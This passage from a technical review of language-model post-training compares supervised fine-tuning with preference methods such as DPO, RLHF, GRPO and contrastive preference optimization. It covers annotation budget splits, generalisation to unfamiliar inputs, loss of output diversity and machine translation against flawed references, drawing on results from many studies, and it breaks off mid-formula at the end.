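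A small amount of SFT largely solved the problem. With the total fixed at 10,000 examples, the researchers compared runs with 1,000, 100 and no demonstrations. They report that using less than 10% of the budget for SFT improved results on tests like GSM8K by 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually as the number of demonstrations rose.

One test question shows the difference. A pair of boots costs five dollars more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs 33 dollars and the other twice as much, so the boots cost 104 dollars. Four versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered as follows:

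| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None after pretraining | "The boots cost $200", with no working |
| 10,000 preference pairs | Numbered steps with wrong equations, ending in the same line five times |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps in the right format, but subtracts the five dollars and gets 94 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 preference pairs | Clear steps and the correct answer, 104 |

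The average lengths of 50 responses show a similar pattern. The model trained on both kinds of data averaged 446 characters, close to the training solutions' average of 457. The model trained only on preference pairs averaged 568, often because its responses rambled.

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the problem to DPO's implicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Here the starting model is the pretrained one, which often gives a bare answer where the training data has a worked solution. The formula for the best possible generator shows how large an advantage the worked solution needs. For the two kinds of answer to become equally likely, the difference in their rewards must be

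$$r_{\text{worked}} - r_{\text{bare}} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{bare}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{worked}\mid x)}$$

Suppose the starting model is a million times more likely to give the bare answer than the worked solution. To become equally likely, the worked solution needs a reward 1.4 points higher with $\beta = 0.1$, the value in these experiments, and 6.9 points higher with $\beta = 0.5$. SFT has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it can teach an unfamiliar format quickly. DPO can then start from a model that already writes worked solutions, so the penalty no longer discourages them.

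When the researchers reduced $\beta$ to weaken the penalty on the pretrained model, its mathematics improved only slightly, which suggests that the penalty explains only part of the problem. The way they made the preference pairs probably matters as well. A Llama model that had already learned from 1,000 worked solutions wrote both answers in each pair. If both answers begin with "Step 1:", the terms for those opening tokens in the DPO loss are identical and cancel out, so the pair doesn't train the model to begin that way. Such pairs can teach a model which of two worked solutions is better without teaching it to write one. A short SFT stage teaches it to write them. It also makes the starting model similar to the one that wrote the pairs, which is how Rafailov and colleagues originally set up DPO.

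Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs can also have a cold start simply because the model never produces a successful answer, and so never receives a reward to learn from. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) describes a test that started reinforcement learning from copies of a model saved at several points during SFT, using three ways of presenting the task. When reinforcement learning started 21% of the way through SFT, all three versions earned zero reward for the whole run, but two of the three began to improve when it started at 43%.

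### What each kind of label costs

Measuring the budget in examples implies that a demonstration and a preference label cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues could calculate actual prices for the mathematics data. At GPT-4o's February 2025 rates, a demonstration cost 0.23 cents and a preference label 0.11 cents, so ten dollars would have bought about 4,300 demonstrations or 9,100 labels.

Human labels cost hundreds of times more, and the price gap between demonstrations and preference judgments is less clear. Raghavendra and colleagues cite one estimate of 50 cents to a dollar for a demonstration and another of 67 cents for a preference judgment. By these figures, a demonstration costs 0.75 to 1.5 times as much as a preference judgment, so preferences are not always cheaper. The comparison must also depend on the task. Choosing between two short summaries takes little time, but a careful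 answer like those Zhou and colleagues wrote for LIMA would presumably cost far more than a dollar.

The researchers then recalculated their results for five price ratios, with a demonstration costing 10, 5, 2, 1, or 0.2 times as much as a preference label. Spending heavily on SFT made sense only when the budget was small or when demonstrations were much cheaper than labels. At most of these ratios, the best plan was to buy some demonstrations first and then spend most of the remaining money on preference labels.

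These calculations leave out the cost of computing, which is also higher for preference training. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took about 12 times as much computation as SFT, though both took little compared with pretraining. For small models, the computing cost hardly matters. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) put it at 0.002 to 0.03 cents per example in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, while even cheap machine-made labels cost about 0.1 cents each.

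### How exact the split has to be

Wang and colleagues published their study in September 2026. It uses the same four tasks and the same five splits, but measures how much a developer loses by missing the best split. Let $r$ be the share of the budget that goes to SFT and $P(r)$ the score of the resulting model. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal region is

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, r : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r') \,\}$$

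If the best split gives 60% accuracy and the tolerance is 10%, every split that reaches 54% is in the region. Wang and colleagues measured the region's width as the difference between the lowest and highest acceptable SFT shares. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters from three families. Their main analysis covers budgets from 5,000 to 15,000 examples, because results at smaller budgets were noisy.

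On most tasks, splits that scored within 10% of the best covered 55% to 75% of the possible range for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. A developer with several thousand examples can therefore choose a poor split and still get most of the benefit. But a 10% loss matters, because methods often differ by about that much. The tests may also explain part of why the split made so little difference. Wang and colleagues scored summaries with ROUGE-L, although ROUGE is a poor guide to which of two good summaries people prefer. On helpfulness, one Qwen model scored about 2.0 before fine-tuning and only about 2.3 after, so no split could do much harm.

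The region was generally wider for larger models, partly because a model with a higher score can lose more points and stay within 10% of its best. When the researchers allowed every model in a family to lose the same number of points, most of the widening remained for the Qwen models. For Llama on mathematics, the trend reversed, and only one split was good enough at 8 billion parameters. So it is unclear whether larger models are really less sensitive to the split.

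An equal split is not a safe default at stricter tolerances. Wang and colleagues compared it with a split that worked well on the smallest model in the family. The table gives the share of tests in which each split fell within the larger model's near-optimal region.

| Task and model family | Small-model search, 5% tolerance | Equal split, 5% tolerance | Small-model search, 10% tolerance | Equal split, 10% tolerance |
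|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 95% | 20% | 100% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 95% | 40% | 95% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Trying five splits on a 1-billion-parameter model with 10,000 examples takes about 100 minutes on one graphics processor and costs about two dollars, the same as a single run on the 8-billion-parameter model.

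Most of these experiments used offline DPO, but Wang and colleagues also tested an on-policy method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several outputs for each prompt, scores them, and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. The results for Llama models followed the same pattern, with larger fluctuations, especially on helpfulness. The rewards in these runs came from the tests for each task, such as correct answers in mathematics, ROUGE-L in summarisation and an existing reward model for helpfulness, and not directly from the preference pairs. The researchers did not test PPO, so the best split for InstructGPT-style RLHF remains unmeasured.

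Which splits between demonstrations and preference labels are near-optimal also depends on how the budget is measured. When demonstrations cost up to ten times as much as preference labels, the near-optimal region for mathematics grew wider. When the budget was computing time, the region became much narrower, because DPO takes two to three times as long as SFT. Only one split was then near-optimal for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the region covered just a quarter of the range at 8 billion parameters, even with a 10% tolerance.

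*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also counts computation rather than labels, and partly contradicts the trend Raghavendra and colleagues found. In this model, better pretraining raises the share that should go to reinforcement learning. But for a given level of pretraining, a larger fine-tuning budget shifts the best split towards SFT, because longer SFT can raise the level that reinforcement learning eventually reaches. The advice to put most of a large budget into preferences therefore applies to annotation, and so far only to fairly small models. It also comes from experiments in which each model was trained and tested on the same task. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a good split stays good when a model is trained on general-purpose data and then used on a task it has not seen.

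## How each method holds up on unfamiliar inputs

People ask models for things that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover, so developers need to know how well each method works on inputs from a different source, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. OpenAI's Reddit-trained models did well on news articles, but that test did not show which stage of training caused this. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT, best-of-N and RLHF on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

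### Three methods on two tasks

For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues reused the Reddit posts, references and human comparisons from the OpenAI study. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the references, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and ran PPO from the SFT model with $\beta = 0.05$. They also applied best-of-16 to summaries from the SFT model. They tested SFT, PPO and best-of-16 on new Reddit posts and on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

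For instruction following, they used existing models, also built on LLaMA 7B, from AlpacaFarm, a public project for studying human feedback. They tested these models on new instructions of the kind used in training and on two unfamiliar test sets. The milder one, AlpacaEval, collects instructions from several public datasets. The harder one has instructions with several linked steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining why each belongs there.

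GPT-4 compared every output with a reference. When Kirk and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's human-labelled pairs of summaries, its choice matched the human one 71.7% of the time on Reddit and 65.5% on news, about as often as people agree with one another.

### Absolute performance and the generalisation gap

A model may do well on unfamiliar inputs because it does well on everything, or because it loses little when the inputs change. Kirk and colleagues measured the loss with the generalisation gap, where $W$ is the win rate against the references:

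$$\text{gap} = W_{\text{familiar}} - W_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

The gap between a model's win rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs is informative only alongside the win rates themselves. A model that falls from 60% to 45% has a gap of 15 points. One that falls from 30% to 25% has a gap of only 5, but its outputs on the unfamiliar inputs are much worse.

| Change of inputs | Order on the unfamiliar inputs | Generalisation gaps |
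|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts to news articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm to AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm to multi-step instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on all five test sets, but the gap between its results on familiar and unfamiliar inputs was clearly smaller than SFT's only for the multi-step instructions. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly, RLHF's win rate over SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. RLHF may therefore have held up slightly better than SFT on AlpacaEval, although the gap does not show it.

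RLHF had no advantage over SFT on news in a small check with human judges. Two people judged each model's summaries of 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles. They preferred the RLHF summaries to the references 48% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, and the SFT summaries 40% and 30% of the time, so RLHF had the larger drop from Reddit to news. GPT-4 judged the same news summaries and preferred RLHF's to the references 24% of the time and SFT's 8%. With so few articles, these differences could easily be due to chance, but RLHF's advantage on news does depend on GPT-4's judgment.

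The multi-step result is the best evidence that RLHF handles a large shift better than SFT, but the SFT model in that comparison was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, rather than from people. Text-davinci-003 also wrote the multi-step instructions and their reference answers. GPT-4 was therefore comparing the SFT model's answers with those of the model it had been trained to imitate, and a perfect imitation would only have tied. The preference labels did come from people. The experiment doesn't show how well SFT on good human-written answers would have held up.

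### What best-of-16 isolates

RLHF adds a reward model to SFT and then trains the generator further, while best-of-16 adds only the reward model. In summarisation, best-of-16 beat RLHF on both Reddit posts and news articles, so the benefit of the preference labels there did not depend on reinforcement learning. RLHF did better at instruction following, and Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why.

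Best-of-16 also helps to explain why performance fell on news. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the fall came from the SFT model and that the reward model transferred almost perfectly. The reward model picked the summary that people preferred in 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs, but people also agree with one another about four points less often on news, so the drop may only reflect less consistent labels. Best-of-16 also had the same generalisation gap as SFT alone, and the gap would have been wider if the reward model had got worse too. Recognising a good news summary may require less knowledge of news than writing one.

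They repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, an older family of models, at five sizes. This time they divided the Reddit data itself, for instance by training on short posts and testing on long ones. At the largest size, best-of-N again beat RLHF, and RLHF beat SFT. They scored the summaries with another reward model trained on OpenAI's comparisons, which presumably favours methods that optimise for such a model.

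### The same shift with newer models

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran the Reddit-to-news test with more methods on Llama 3.1 8B in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. GPT-5-nano judged the outputs against the references. All the fine-tuned models in this table learned only from Reddit data.

| Training | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news | Gap |
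|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

The three preference-trained models score within two points of one another on news, and all score more than 20 points above SFT. But their gaps between Reddit and news range from −15 to 32. DPO has the largest gap because it did very well on Reddit. PPO's gap is negative because training made the model worse at Reddit summaries than the SFT model it started from, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to PPO's instability. Ranking the methods by gap would put DPO last, below a pretrained model that loses to the news references 84% of the time.

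Adding news references to the Reddit references also helped SFT, which then reached 57.3% on news, almost as high as preference training on Reddit alone. Preference labels therefore partly substitute for references from the new domain.

On a milder shift, the methods barely differed. Models trained on answers to engineering questions and tested on cooking questions won 60.1% of comparisons after SFT alone and 61.5% after both SFT and DPO. Some answers treated cooking as an engineering problem, and when the judge was told to penalise this, the win rates fell to 57.1% and 57.6%.

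The evidence indicates that preference training usually gives better outputs than SFT on unfamiliar inputs, largely because it gives better outputs in general. Whether it also loses less when the inputs change depends on the algorithm and the size of the shift. This research is often summarised as "RLHF generalises better than SFT". Kirk and colleagues nearly make that claim in their abstract, but in their conclusion they call the results "mixed" once performance on familiar inputs is taken into account. They include both versions in their conference slides, heading one slide "Generalisation: RLHF is better than SFT" and later answering "It depends!" to the question of RLHF or SFT.

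### The cost in diversity

Kirk and colleagues also measured how much a model's outputs vary. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs and compared the 16 with one another, which gives per-input diversity. They then took one summary from each input and compared those, which gives across-input diversity. One measure counts distinct runs of words, with a correction for length. Another uses a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, to estimate how much the outputs differ in meaning. The largest OPT models, averaged over the three ways of dividing the Reddit data, scored as follows:

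| Measure | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Per input, wording | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Per input, meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Across inputs, wording | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Across inputs, meaning | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary each time it saw the same post, but different summaries for different posts. After RLHF, LLaMA also lost much of its diversity per input and a little across inputs, as if it had learned a consistent style. Best-of-16 showed no loss across inputs on these two measures, so the reward model alone cannot explain LLaMA's loss. A third measure, based on how often outputs contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference for LLaMA. Kirk and colleagues also found no clear difference in diversity on instruction-following tasks, possibly because these measures suit short texts.

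Low diversity does little harm to someone who wants one good summary. It matters more for stories, brainstorming, and hard problems where a user samples many attempts hoping that one succeeds.

The RLHF objective can explain much of the loss of diversity. Suppose 60% of people prefer one style of summary and 40% another, and the starting model uses both equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preferred style has a reward only 0.41 points higher. But the generator that maximizes the RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.05$ makes that style $e^{0.41/0.05}$, or more than 3,000, times as likely as the other, so the minority's style almost disappears. SFT on summaries written by the same people, each in the style they prefer, would train the model toward a 60–40 split. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a more general version of this result for groups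 with conflicting preferences.

### Why a stronger KL penalty did not help

With $\beta = 1$, the same calculation gives a 60–40 split. A stronger KL penalty should restore diversity, because as $\beta$ grows the best generator under the objective approaches the SFT model, which is diverse. But when Kirk and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1, stronger penalties reduced per-input diversity and generally made the summaries worse. Presumably the PPO runs had not reached the best generator.

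Later experiments show that the penalty can preserve diversity. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports tests of several penalty strengths on a small Qwen model, using reinforcement learning with checkable answers. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty kept diversity at 0.93, compared with 0.91 before training, and the model found a correct answer within eight attempts 82.5% of the time. On a mathematics task, the same penalty cut that success rate to 20.7%, while a method that replayed correct solutions from earlier in training reached 81.6%. Staying close to the starting model preserves diversity if that model is already diverse, but it can prevent the model from learning the task.

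The penalty also combines two pressures that developers might want to control separately. It can be rewritten as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi_\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more outputs. Reducing the divergence therefore favours varied outputs, but it also favours outputs that the starting model already found likely. *Diverse Preference Learning* proposes giving each term its own weight, so that developers can increase diversity without also tying the model more closely to its starting point.

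*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) instead proposes reversing the direction of the divergence. The usual version averages over the trained model's outputs, so the penalty for abandoning an answer is small. If the starting model splits evenly between two answers and training eliminates one, the divergence is 0.69, a penalty of 0.035 reward points at $\beta = 0.05$. The reversed version averages over the starting model's outputs, so it becomes infinite if any answer that the starting model gives disappears completely.

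### Where in training diversity disappears

The comparison between SFT and RLHF doesn't show how SFT changes a pretrained model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras followed the open Olmo 3 models through three training routes and measured how much their outputs differed in meaning on 15 tasks. Each change in this table is a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

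| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with no SFT or DPO | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed more diversity than any other training stage on both routes that used it. The Think model's SFT data came from the outputs of two models, while the Instruct model's came from a wider range of sources. The researchers think this explains why the two routes lost different amounts of diversity during SFT. However, the datasets also differed in other ways, and the Instruct route started from the Think model after SFT. Turning off the Think model's reasoning did not restore the lost diversity.

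The Llama summarisation experiments also suggest that the training data matters. With the original Reddit references, the SFT model scored 0.46 for diversity of meaning, and adding DPO reduced this to 0.24. When a larger model wrote new target summaries for the news articles, diversity fell to 0.07 or 0.08 with the offline methods. SFT on those summaries raised the news win rate to 83.4%. However, about 10% of the DPO model's summaries followed a template beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human references. The judge did not penalise this because each summary read well on its own.

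The SFT loss may contribute too, since it lowers the probability of every token but the target. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that this can continue until hardly any alternatives remain, especially when training data is limited. Their modified loss largely stops lowering these probabilities once the target is the most likely token. When users could sample repeatedly and keep the best output, the modified loss improved a Llama model's results by 5 points in chat and 8 in code.

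SFT can also increase diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models begin with more diversity than the target data and others with less, and that SFT can move either kind towards the data. This is consistent with the SFT loss, which tends to make a model reproduce the spread of its training examples. That spread is much wider in text from thousands of Reddit users than in text from two related language models.

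In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made the trained side dominant, even on topics absent from training. They also made the models worse at arguing the other side when told to, mostly because the models could no longer recognise which answer expressed it. For DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made this worse.

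### Counting only the good outputs

A model that makes many different mistakes scores well on diversity. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the pretrained model's diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of grade-school maths problems, while the Think model solved 93%. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 57% to 64% of the lost diversity was still missing in mathematics. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% was still missing, so nearly all of that loss came from eliminating mistakes.

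Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built quality into the measure itself. They asked models for 32 programs in response to each of 108 open-ended tasks and treated two programs as the same if they gave the same outputs on every test input. One version of their measure is

$$\text{effective diversity} = \frac{\text{number of distinct valid programs}}{\text{number of programs sampled}}$$

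If an SFT model writes 12 valid programs out of 32, all different, it scores 0.38 (12/32). If a preference-trained model writes 28 valid programs out of 32 but only 16 different ones, it scores 0.50 (16/32), even though it repeats itself more.

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models repeated themselves more among valid programs, but wrote so many more valid ones that their effective diversity was higher than that of SFT models. The advantage was large for reinforcement learning but not statistically significant for DPO alone. Preference-trained models also scored higher in creative writing, where a language model judged both quality and similarity. For programs, "valid" meant only that the code ran and returned something on every test, so a stricter standard might change the result.

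Quality-adjusted measures therefore reverse the verdict for someone who will discard the bad outputs and keep the rest. They don't reverse it for someone who already gets good outputs and wants them to differ. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tried to serve both by changing the reward. They multiplied each answer's quality score by a measure of how many of the model's other answers to the same prompt differed from it in meaning. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, they obtained these results:

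| Training | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the chat model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO with a quality reward | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO with quality multiplied by diversity | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Ordinary GRPO improved quality but reduced diversity, while the modified reward improved both. When asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, a 70-billion-parameter chat model recommended Amazon every time. After training with the modified reward, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with different reasons each time.

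## Machine translation when the reference is worse than the model

Several of the comparisons so far trained SFT on Reddit users' own summaries, which are easy to improve on. Machine translation should be a harder test for preference training, because professional translators have produced large collections of careful references. However, *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf et al., 2024) argues that strong models now often translate better than those references, and that continuing to imitate the references holds the models back.

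### How good the references are

Xu and colleagues took human translations from FLORES-200, with 2,009 sentences for each direction between English and five other languages (German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian). They translated the same sentences with GPT-4 and with ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter model made by training LLaMA-2 further on non-English text and then running SFT on human translations.

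Two quality models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, then scored all three versions. Both are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict how good a translation is. They need only the source sentence and the translation, so they can score a reference like any other translation.

| Direction | Translation | KIWI-XXL score | Rated above the reference | XCOMET score | Rated above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
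| Into English | Reference | 85.3 | – | 88.8 | – |
| Into English | ALMA | 88.3 | 73% | 92.7 | 60% |
| Into English | GPT-4 | 89.2 | 79% | 94.7 | 54% |
| Out of English | Reference | 87.9 | – | 94.4 | – |
| Out of English | ALMA | 85.6 | 42% | 93.1 | 35% |
| Out of English | GPT-4 | 87.3 | 49% | 94.2 | 38% |

The way FLORES-200 was made probably explains part of the difference between directions. Translators started with English sentences and translated them into the other languages. For translation into English, the reference is therefore the original sentence, and the source is a human translation of it. If that translation contains a mistake, a faithful model output will match the source better than the original does.

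This seems to have happened in Xu and colleagues' example of a flawed reference, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years". In the Chinese source, Martelly has been selected for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council (CEP) for the fifth time, and both models translated it roughly that way. But Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, so the English reference probably means the fifth council of his presidency. The scores for translation out of English are a better guide to the quality of professional translation, and the references kept a small lead there.

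Human judges also favour the references, though not always. In *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models* (Zhu, Trenous and colleagues, 2024), two professional translators scored the reference and four outputs from VicunaMT, a 7-billion-parameter model, for each sentence. The references scored highest on average, but the output from the model's most thorough search beat the reference 21% of the time. One reference placed an event in "a city south of Nürnberg" instead of Nuremberg's southern district and left out the date.

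*Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (Wu, Nagata and colleagues, 2024) ranked translations from ChatGPT, DeepL and people by how many source words a program could match to words in the translation. A large share of the human references came last and became the rejected outputs. A low score can indicate an omission, but the ranking may also penalise translators who rephrased freely.

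### Contrastive preference optimization

Xu and colleagues argue that the quality of the references caps the quality of a model trained with SFT, because SFT minimises the difference between the model's output and the reference. They also point out that SFT never shows the model a flawed translation to avoid, such as a fluent sentence that omits a phrase.

Reference quality can't strictly cap the quality of a model trained on the references, since ALMA had learned from human translations and both quality models still scored its translations into English above the references. Pretraining supplies knowledge that the references lack, and a model doesn't have to learn translators' occasional mistakes. More plausibly, further imitation adds little once a model is this good.

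To teach the model what to reject, Xu and colleagues formed a triplet for each source sentence from the reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's translation. They averaged the two quality scores, labelled the highest-scoring version preferred and the lowest rejected, and discarded the third. The rejected version was often a good translation with a small fault. They then continued training ALMA with a new loss, contrastive preference optimization (CPO):

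$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta g) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x), \qquad g = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}$$

Here $g$ measures how much more likely the preferred translation is than the rejected one under the model. The $\sigma$ term is the DPO loss without the starting model. DPO stores and runs both models, so dropping one roughly halves the memory and time. Dropping the starting model also changes what the loss measures. When DPO begins, the trained model and the starting model are identical, so every pair has a loss of 0.69. In CPO, a pair starts with a loss above 0.69 if the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected translation.

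Xu and colleagues justify the change with a theorem. They replace DPO's starting model with an ideal one that always produces the preferred translation. The resulting DPO loss, plus a constant, is at most the simplified loss, so reducing the simplified loss lowers an upper bound on this DPO loss. Ordinary DPO doesn't use such an ideal model, so the theorem doesn't show that the two methods are equivalent.

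The last term of the loss is the SFT loss on the preferred translation. It helps keep that translation from becoming less likely, which can happen with DPO.

### Better targets or something to reject

Xu and colleagues trained ALMA with CPO on about 22,000 sentences, updating only 12 million parameters, and called the result ALMA-R. To test whether better targets are enough, they also gave ALMA extra SFT on the preferred translations alone. The scores below are averages over test sets from the annual WMT translation competition.

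| Model | KIWI-XXL, out of English | XCOMET, out of English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA (SFT on human translations) | 82.7 | 92.8 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
| ALMA, then SFT on preferred translations | 82.4 | 92.5 | 82.0 | 88.4 |
| ALMA, then DPO | 82.1 | 92.3 | 81.4 | 86.6 |
| ALMA, then CPO | 85.7 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4 | 83.8 | 93.2 | 82.6 | 89.4 |

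For translation into English, SFT on the preferred translations achieved about half of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL and 70% of its gain on XCOMET. SFT achieved none of the gain for translation out of English, so CPO's benefit there depended on the rejected translations, which also had to be realistic. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with copies of the preferred translations with some words deleted and others swapped, CPO's KIWI-XXL score out of English fell from 85.7 to 83.1, close to ALMA's starting score.

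DPO also used the rejected translations, but it made ALMA slightly worse. The missing SFT term seems to be the main reason, because adding it to DPO improved the results significantly. Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, found the same on 18,000 new preference pairs. When they started from TowerInstruct-7B, a translation model trained with SFT, DPO with an SFT term matched CPO almost exactly, and both beat SFT on the preferred translations.

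### Why overlap with the references fell

CPO lowered ALMA's BLEU score for translation out of English from 31.9 to 27.0, while SFT on the preferred translations lowered it only to 30.9. Xu and colleagues argue that BLEU is a poor measure of strong systems, which can word a good translation in many different ways.

A rerun by Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, points to another cause. They measured overlap with chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words. All figures here are for translation out of English.

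| Training after ALMA | XCOMET | KIWI-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 81.2 | 49.5 |
| SFT on preferred translations | 92.4 | 81.7 | 50.3 |
| CPO | 92.8 | 83.6 | 47.7 |
| CPO, no references among the candidates | 92.4 | 82.0 | 50.7 |
| SFT on references only | 92.4 | 81.9 | 50.1 |
| CPO, reference always preferred | 87.0 | 80.0 | 39.8 |

Removing the references restored the overlap but eliminated two-thirds of the KIWI-XXL gain. When the reference was always the preferred translation, CPO made the model worse on every measure, even though SFT on those references helped slightly. A likely explanation is that people wrote all the preferred translations and machines produced all the rejected ones, so the model could reduce the loss by avoiding anything typical of machine translation, whether or not it was a mistake.

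Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues largely avoided the problem by generating 50 translations of each sentence with ALMA itself and pairing better ones with worse ones. Training on well-chosen pairs gave scores of 92.9, 83.5 and 49.1, about as good as using GPT-4 and the references. Training worked best when the rejected translations were moderately worse than ALMA's usual output, and very bad ones helped less. The study had no human evaluation.

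### When the same models choose and grade

Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to choose the training pairs for ALMA-R and to evaluate it, so the model may have learned what these metrics reward, including their mistakes. When they chose pairs with only one of the metrics, both scores rose by about the same amount. The score on BLEURT, a learned metric outside their family, also rose. They also argue that SFT and DPO would have raised the scores too if the metrics were easy to exploit, but this argument is weak because CPO may be better at fitting whatever the labels reward.

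BLEURT is not a fully independent check either. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of using one metric to help produce translations and a related one to evaluate them. In one test, a model wrote 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence, and the researchers used COMET, an older relative of XCOMET, to select one. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. Selecting with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, because learned metrics share training data and designs and therefore tend to share errors. Pombal and colleagues expect a weaker effect when a metric only shapes training, as in CPO.

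*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) trained translation models directly to raise learned metrics. With some metrics, training collapsed and the models produced poor translations that scored highly.

Human evaluation partly supports the claims about ALMA-R. Bilingual speakers scored English translations of 400 Chinese sentences from 0 to 6, giving ALMA-R an average of 5.16 and ALMA 4.86. ALMA-R won 37.5% of the comparisons, ALMA won 22.2%, and the rest were ties. So the improvement over ALMA was real for translation from Chinese to English. But the speakers didn't judge the references, GPT-4 or the model given SFT on preferred translations, so this evaluation can't test the claims about them.

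Agrawal and colleagues later asked one linguist per direction to rate five systems from 0 to 100 on 200 sentences:

| System | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.0 | 79.1 |
| Google Translate | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| TowerInstruct-13B | 86.5 | 69.1 |
| ALMA-R (13B) | 85.0 | 66.0 |
| TowerInstruct-7B | 83.3 | 68.7 |

The differences on German were not statistically significant. On Chinese, ALMA-R came last, 13 points behind GPT-4 and no better than models trained with SFT. Up to a quarter of the Chinese source sentences had problems, which may have hurt the open models more. Even so, these ratings don't support the claim that ALMA-R matches GPT-4. The best automatic metric in the same study agreed with the linguist on the top translation less than half of the time.

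### Labels from professional translators

Zhu and colleagues avoided most of this circularity by training on their translators' scores. They compared three ways of continuing to train VicunaMT on about 4,400 sentences, and measured the results with COMET:

| Further training | Average COMET score |
|---|---|
| None | 81.25 |
| SFT on the references | 82.07 |
| SFT on the highest-rated translations | 82.06 |
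| Preference training on all five translations | 83.00 |

Replacing the references with the highest-rated translations made no difference, although many of these were the references themselves. The advantage came from comparing good translations with worse ones. SFT on more reference data, up to 1.4 million sentence pairs, never reached the preference-trained model's score. In a human evaluation, translators scored that model 2.5% to 5.0% above the one fine-tuned on references, with a margin of error of 1.7 points.

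The labels here carried more information than a simple choice. For two translations, Zhu and colleagues' preference loss is

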